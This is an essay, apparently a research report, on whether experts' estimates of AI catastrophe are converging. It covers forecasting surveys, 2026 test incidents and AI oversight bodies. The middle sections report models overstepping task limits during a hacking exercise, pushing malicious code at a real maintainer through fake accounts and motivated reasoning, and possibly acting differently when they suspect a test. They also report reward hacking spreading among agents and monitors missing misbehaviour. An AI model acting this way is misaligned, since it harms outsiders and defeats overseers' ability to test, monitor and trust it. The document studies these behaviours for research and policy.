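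The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and concerned participants would worry less if it was no. But the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

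An example from the study shows why the effect was so small. A sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that a warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appears, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 3.4%, and if it does not, her estimate falls to 0.4%. She thinks the sign is only about 3.5 times as likely to appear if there will be a catastrophe as if there will not.

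The institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them together, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This is doubtful as a general rule. Chemists and meteorologists disagreed strongly about the ozone hole until the flights of 1987, even though they already knew which gases to measure to find out who was right. But nobody in the 2023 study found a comparable test for AI.

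The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Neither progress in many AI abilities nor AI's near-term economic effects seemed likely to change many minds. If the participants were right about this, AI could advance very quickly without much narrowing their disagreement about catastrophe.

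The two groups' estimates were closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as AI causing a large fall in population or in human well-being. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of these at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. Several sceptics also found their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

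### Who was right about AI progress?

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
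|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each result was two to four times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But AI advanced faster than expected in general, which helps explain all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker.

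Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as clean energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. An expert who foresaw the Olympiad result has shown some skill in predicting AI progress, but the institute has so far found no relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of catastrophe.

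Progress since then has also been faster than most people forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, which was higher than most forecasts. AI reached 94% in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026.

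Todd had argued in 2025 that AI might match people by 2030, so he had a stake in the result, though he lists his own mistakes. He also notes that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or national income by now. Some groups did well even at forecasting capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills, but close on most other tests. Forecasts of a single test therefore depended heavily on who was asked.

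### Closer on AI's impact

Two surveys of different people cannot show whether anyone has changed their mind, so the institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same people every month. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

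In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered again nine months later, in Wave 8 of the survey (April and May 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

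| Average forecast level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Both groups raised their forecasts, but superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. They had underestimated AI progress more than the experts had, so this larger change is what we would expect if they were learning from evidence. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, the median superforecaster thought that by 2028 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median expert thought this would happen by 2030.

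The averages do not show that individuals within each group agree more than before. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than a whole level and 11% lowered it by that much.

The scale also measures how much a technology matters, regardless of whether it does harm. Agriculture is on level 9, though few people regret its invention. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Someone can therefore come to believe that AI will transform the world without becoming more afraid of it.

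Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found a similar pattern in interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI would keep getting better at programming and mathematics and would gradually start to develop AI on its own. They disagreed about what would follow. University researchers were more likely than those at the leading AI companies to doubt that progress would then become explosive.

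### The odds of catastrophe in 2026

In wave 9 of the panel, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They also gave estimates for two scenarios of progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for these scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) is the source for the middle column, which assumes nothing about the speed of progress.

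| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

These answers suggest that evidence about capabilities matters more to the disagreement than the 2023 study indicated. Suppose two experts accept the medians in the table, but one is sure that progress will be slow and puts the risk by 2100 at 2%, while the other is sure that it will be rapid and puts the risk at 10%. If AI then advances rapidly, the first expert should move up to 10%, and the two will agree. But many panellists differ for other reasons, and they will still disagree. In their written explanations, some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident.

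The published summary of Wave 9 gives no superforecaster medians for this question and does not show how widely the experts' answers varied, so it cannot show whether the 2022 gap remains. It does give both groups' answers about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of that by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. The two groups thus largely agree that AI will probably do serious harm.

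The question about a 10% death toll is almost the same as one in the 2022 tournament. The AI experts' median for 2100 fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026, closer to the superforecasters' 2.13%. But the two panels consisted of different experts, and the institute chose the later one from a wider range of backgrounds. That alone could account for the fall, so it doesn't show that experts became calmer while AI was advancing faster than they had predicted. The same 264 people answered the question about impact twice, but Wave 9 has only one set of answers about catastrophe.

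A group chosen differently gave much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its upcoming attendees. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the average was 34%.

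People who think the danger is small seldom work on preventing it and are unlikely to be invited to such a meeting. The organisers said that the sample probably leans towards people who were already worried. One critical reader estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety, let alone AI research as a whole. The 25% is therefore a fair measure of opinion in one influential circle, but not of expert opinion in general.

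The survey is more useful for showing that people inside that circle can agree that very capable AI is a few years away and still disagree widely about its danger. Half of the respondents gave a date between 2031 and 2036 for AI that could do more than 90% of today's jobs, but their estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who expected such AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates could account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

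Some prominent researchers have sounded more worried since Wave 9 closed. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These statements are little evidence of what the rest of the field thinks, because researchers who had not changed their minds were unlikely to make news.

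### Different questions, different people

The most widely quoted estimates come from studies that asked different people about different events:

| Who answered | When | What they were asked about | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Concerned group | 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% |
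| Sceptical group | 2023 | The same | 0.12% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Panel experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 5% |

The two medians of 5% are not a sign of agreement, because the groups' definitions of catastrophe differed. An AI takeover that left everyone alive could count as a catastrophe for the AI researchers and the safety leaders, but not for the panel experts. Only the panel would count a disaster that killed a billion people if humanity then recovered. The safety leaders also differed among themselves about what disempowerment meant. One of them put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

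Estimates depend just as much on how large a disaster counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The panel's experts had put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Both sets of answers could be right, because the 272 experts were considering outcomes such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the panel's threshold of a tenth of humanity is over 800 million people.

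Survey results can depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using nearly the same question as the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' 5%. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people are more likely to attend such events.

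The same set of answers can produce different headline figures depending on which average is used. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Small changes of wording also have large effects when people are unused to thinking about tiny probabilities. When the 2022 tournament's organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, rephrasing the question lowered the median estimate from 5% to one in 15 million. Wording affects specialists' answers too, though less. In the 2023 survey, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question.

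Some surveys measure researchers' worries or policy preferences rather than how likely they think catastrophe is. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is based on an open question to more than 4,000 researchers about what worried them most, and concludes that existential threat is not a leading concern. A researcher could give catastrophe a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the greater worry because it is already happening. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That does not show that they think catastrophe is likely, since the sceptic who called 1% a high risk might have given the same answer.

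AI models now make such forecasts too, but they are not an independent check on human forecasts. The median forecast of four leading models, which the institute began publishing in September 2026, was a 12.3% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) got its figure using the wording of the 2023 survey of researchers. Both figures are higher than the human medians for similar questions. The models learned from human writing, including arguments about AI risk and probably some of these surveys, so they may repeat human errors.

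The simplest way to find out whether experts' views on AI catastrophe are converging would be to ask the same panel the Wave 9 question again and publish the spread of answers within each group. The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030, which should make it clearer whether people who forecast AI well over eight years also tend to agree about its dangers.

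## Can evidence about AI risk take the forms that settled earlier disputes?

In the earlier disputes, evidence often gave specialists a reason to change their minds, whereas surveys about AI catastrophe can only record that experts have changed theirs. It also helped when researchers agreed on what they were estimating, and when the thing they studied didn't change too quickly. AI models misbehaved in several tests during 2026, and the results show how far evidence about AI can meet these conditions.

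### Are there smaller harms that reveal the larger one?

Many smokers had died of lung cancer before anyone did a large study. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a model that ignores its limits and harms people while pursuing a task. One model came close in July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI had told several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with their internet access left on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 went after a real target, submitting malicious code to a stranger's software project and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

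eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that a person rejected the code and that investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports repeated lapses, with unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the model's 43 runs.

A worried expert can argue that an early case should look like this, because the model overstepped its task and deceived people to complete it. AISI admitted that the severity surprised it. But The Record reports that AISI also asked for "caution and nuance", because its own choices had partly made the incident possible. It had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. Cyber Daily adds that AISI had not realised it needed to tell models with alignment training to avoid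 tricking people.

Such incidents also seem rare. After finding that its models had broken into outside systems during other tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the incidents it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

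That total is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves when it gets the chance. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to be examined closely, and in many of those the model may have had no reason to misbehave. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 had both internet access and a reason to overstep, and it did so in 21% of runs. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to examine the transcripts. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's report on the test, notes that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

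Inferring the risk of a catastrophe from incidents like these is harder still. The first smokers with lung cancer had the disease people were worried about, so researchers could count cases. AI researchers have to extrapolate from minor harms to an enormous one, and from today's models to stronger ones. Experts can disagree badly about much easier extrapolations. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how American agencies in the 1970s drew wildly different estimates of the danger of chemicals from the same studies, because they made different assumptions about low doses.

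In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. They therefore expect a system that badly misreads its instructions to fail long before it could do great damage. This is the best reason to expect useful warnings of dangerous AI, but it depends on people being careful about handing over control and on systems behaving much the same with little power as with a lot.

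If the danger appears only once AI can resist correction, earlier failures might look equally manageable whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The Kuwait oil fires were weak evidence about nuclear winter for the same reason.

### Is there a natural analogue?

Cosmic rays were evidence that colliders were safe because they had long caused similar collisions in nature without disaster. There is no comparable natural evidence about AI. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, which compares AI with the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and colliders, points out that no human has ever dealt with an intelligence more capable than all humans.

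People use looser comparisons instead. The concerned forecasters in the 2023 study thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Neither comparison puts an upper limit on the risk. Electricity does not make plans, so its safety record cannot show that a technology that does will be safe. The mammals' extinction is a reason to worry, but people design AI and can test it first, which the mammals could not do with humans.

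Current AI systems may be the best available analogue for future ones that might be dangerous. Models already outperform nearly everyone at mathematics, and no disaster has followed. But skill at proofs gives a system little control over anything, so this is evidence only against the view that any superhuman ability is dangerous, which few worried experts hold. Nuclear winter researchers have better analogues in wildfires and volcanic eruptions.

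### Can researchers test AI in stages?

AI is easier to experiment on than bacteria in one respect. Researchers can return a model to the same moment repeatedly and change one fact each time.

Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the July incident, using a simulation with no internet connection. Models on long tasks periodically replace their records with a summary and continue from it. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed wording that described the people as simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would do harm.

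With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It had the relevant information and could state the right conclusion, so ignorance does not explain its behaviour.

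The team also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route the model had found must be part of the exercise. All 15 favoured continuing. The team calls this *motivated reasoning* and suspects that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task, but it lacked the training data to check.

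To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% |
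| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% |

Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) says the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes a model more useful, so companies cannot simply train it away.

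So far this looks like the recombinant DNA dispute, in which researchers tested specific fears and adjusted the safeguards. But an AI model may act differently if it can tell it is being tested, whereas a mouse in the polyoma experiments would have produced the same antibodies either way. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. AISI could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at spotting a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

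GPT-6 Astra's attacks, by contrast, may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated. AISI still advises treating such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had described real targets as simulated.

Containment has also failed. After an incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not hold its most capable systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Some behaviour may not appear until the later stages. Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before wider use inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only during that use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview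 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

A model that does well alone may do badly in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

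One OpenAI model broke the rule 7% of the time when working alone. In a team, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

An expert who isn't worried can find support in the same study. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another experiment, two warnings from honest teammates cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 2. When agents in large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start.

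### Are there independent lines of evidence?

AISI and Anthropic analysed the July incident separately, and both concluded that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported incidents of their own. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, used different tasks and also found that models broke rules they had been told to follow. Because several developers and research teams have reported misbehaviour, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model or a mistake by one team.

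These studies could still share a flaw, because they all measured how models behave when honest work does not succeed. In the July test, the tasks had no apparent solution. AISI's later simulations began with a record of failed attempts, and in Vaid's experiments no correct program could pass every test. Behavior under these conditions matters because real work often goes badly, but it may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when its task is going well.

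AISI used the same model, Opus 5, to run its simulations and to classify the results, so a blind spot in that model could affect both. It also relied heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act, which may not reflect why they act. Vaid instead trained a detector on the internal activity of a small open model to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 1 meant explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The margins of error overlapped, so this is only weak evidence that the model treated acceptance as permission.

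A more basic similarity to nuclear winter is that nearly all this evidence concerns one step in a longer chain. Misbehaviour would end in catastrophe only if the model were also able to do enormous damage, people failed to stop it, and the damage were beyond repair. Experts could come to agree that models break rules under pressure and still disagree as much as ever about the other steps.

### Is there an agreed quantity to estimate?

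Climate scientists disagreed for decades about the size of climate sensitivity, but they agreed on what they were trying to measure. AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, as AI Impacts observed in 2023. Surveys since then have defined catastrophe in several ways.

Even with a shared definition, a single probability would mix randomness with ignorance, a problem Lohn (2026) describes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. If you have seen only three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank, you know that the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. If you guess that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, you will say one in three. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against, and how much is unknown.

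By this method, an expert who puts the risk at 25% could mean that a quarter of the weight is on catastrophe, three-quarters is against it, and nothing is unknown. She could also mean that 0.1% is on catastrophe, 0.3% is against it, and the other 99.6% is unknown. A survey would record both estimates as 25%, but more research would probably change the second much more than the first.

An agreed quantity is most likely to come from measuring something smaller, such as how often a model oversteps its limits. Researchers can measure this directly, but their results are not yet consistent. Mythos 5.1 attempted the final step of an attack in 0.3% of AISI's simulations, while eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulations of the same model. The scenarios and definitions differed, so both figures can be right. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step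 in AISI's 100 exercises, but it often continued the attack when AISI placed it in the middle of the July incident. The rate of misbehaviour depends on the situation as well as the model, and researchers have not agreed on a standard situation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they treat the lack of agreement among experts as evidence that the field is immature. They accept that an immature field is usually safe, since physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb. But they argue that AI is different because companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding how they work.

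They are right that disagreement is no reason to relax, but it is weaker evidence of a field's immaturity than they suggest. Atmospheric chemists disagreed about the ozone hole even though they knew a great deal about the stratosphere. They also recommend judging the arguments directly instead of counting experts. This is reasonable advice, but it is unlikely to end the dispute, since the forecasters of 2023 spent eight weeks judging the arguments and hardly changed their minds.

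### Does AI hold still long enough?

Carbon dioxide traps heat today as it did in 1979. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, which otherwise favours the comparison with chemicals and radiation, concedes that new AI models keep appearing and that small changes can alter how safe they are. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and the incident took place in July. When AISI published its analysis in October, it was also reporting on newer models that behaved differently. It had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model so often recognised that it was in a simulation. UK AISI has also found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months.

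However, developers can keep a copy of any single model and rerun it unchanged years later, which nobody can do with a planet or a patient. Some findings may also still hold for later models. Every model that AISI questioned about the maintainer gave some of the same bad arguments, so the cause may lie in how companies train models generally.

Rankings of models are less durable. Opus 5.5 was the most honest model in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Nuclear winter researchers face a milder version of this problem, because arsenals and building materials change but the physics of fire and smoke does not.

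### What would each side expect next?

Evidence from 2026 should have moved people who thought that alignment training already kept models within their limits. It should have moved moderate sceptics much less. Suppose a worried expert had given a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour like this by now, and a sceptic had given 60%, expecting some failures on the way to a manageable technology. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, which would raise a 1% estimate of catastrophe to only 1.6%. Predictions about what happens next differ more:

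| Finding in 2026 | What a worried expert would expect | What an unworried expert would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Anthropic models attack less but suspect tests more | Attacks return when models cannot tell that they are in a test | Attacks stay rare there too |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | More capable models keep overstepping, or pass the tests and overstep in use | Further training fixes the fault, and later models behave as well in use as in tests |
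| Cheating spreads among agents | It spreads through large groups doing real work, faster than reviewers can stop it | Warnings and better checks keep it rare |

The first row comes closest to the flights into the ozone hole, because the two sides predict different results and researchers could check which occur. One way is to compare models' behavior in tests with their behavior in ordinary work, where they seldom suspect a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the company's internal use. Investigators would need to watch for small oversteps, because ordinary work rarely offers the chance of a large one. They also could not rely on the models' own explanations.

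If attacks stayed rare, the sceptics would have good evidence that training had improved the models now in use. Worried experts could accept that and still doubt that the result would hold for systems strong enough to resist correction. Similarly, the polyoma tests in weakened bacteria did not show what would happen in a hardier strain.

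## Who could settle the dispute about AI risk, and who gains if it stays open?

AI companies hold much of the evidence that could test those predictions, such as records of how their models behave in ordinary use. Two international panels and several government institutes now assess AI risk. The panels cannot demand company records, and the British and American institutes mostly see what companies agree to show them.

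### Two panels, one chairman

The older panel grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a regular review of the science. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently, but are improving in some of them, such as working without supervision. They also find that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. They reviewed research published before December 2025, so the report does not cover the hacking incident of July 2026.

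More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The advisers could comment, but the writers had the final say. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed a draft. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to develop like a normal technology. The Surgeon General's committee of 1962, by contrast, excluded anyone with a public position on smoking.

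The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who serve until February 2029. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American complaint that the panel was a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank. Members come from companies, governments and universities, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, but they must promise not to take instructions from any government. The panel may not consider military uses of AI.

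The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026, after three months' work. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that the gap between what AI can do and how well people manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A full report is due in 2027.

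Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the older panel, also co-chairs this one. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), he said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true, but Weinberg observed that no finite experiment can prove anything totally harmless, so the lack of a guarantee is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

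At least three other members of the UN panel worked on the older panel's report, and the UN report cites that report for several of its main points about testing. Governments should therefore not count the two panels as independent lines of evidence when they agree.

| Body | Who chose the members | Who had to agree to the text | Evidence it could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon General's committee, 1962–64 | A health official, after the tobacco industry and others could veto names | All ten members | Published studies, while companies withheld their own |
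| IPCC | Elected scientists, from governments' nominees | The authors, and governments for the summary | Published research |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominated the advisers | The chair and the writers | Existing research |
| UN panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposed them and the General Assembly appointed them | The members, in broad terms | Existing research |

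Unlike the IPCC's summary, neither AI report needed governments' approval. This kept diplomats out of the drafting but makes the findings easy for governments to ignore. The United States matters most here because it has about three-quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. It voted against the UN panel that wrote one of the reports, and it was not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the other.

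The lack of company data is the more serious weakness. The United Nations panel found that government experts mainly receive the test data "that developers choose to share", and companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. The tobacco committee had a similar problem but could still settle the main question because anyone could count deaths among smokers. Outsiders cannot see how often a model oversteps its limits inside a company.

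### Government testers

Testing institutes can produce new evidence instead of reviewing what others have published. The UK AI Security Institute's analysis of the July incident is the best example so far. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and eWeek has since reported that Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing.

The American equivalent, a small division of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

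The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a separate American scheme, which began with an executive order in June 2026. Officials design secret tests of how well a model can hack. If a model reaches a secret threshold, officials ask its developer to give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to selected partners. Taking part is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the results.

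*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the details of the tests in August, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The White House still had not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some hacking tests could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them secret, but secret results cannot bring outside experts closer to agreement. Physicists could judge Plaga's dispute with CERN only because both sides had published.

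### Wait for evidence, or require it?

Both panels describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may impose rules that do no good and are hard to remove, but the harm may come first if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before making rules can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, for example, the company fixed it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers often advise firms not to write down dangers, because an engineer's email about a design fault can cause them to lose a lawsuit. A good safety record can also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded.

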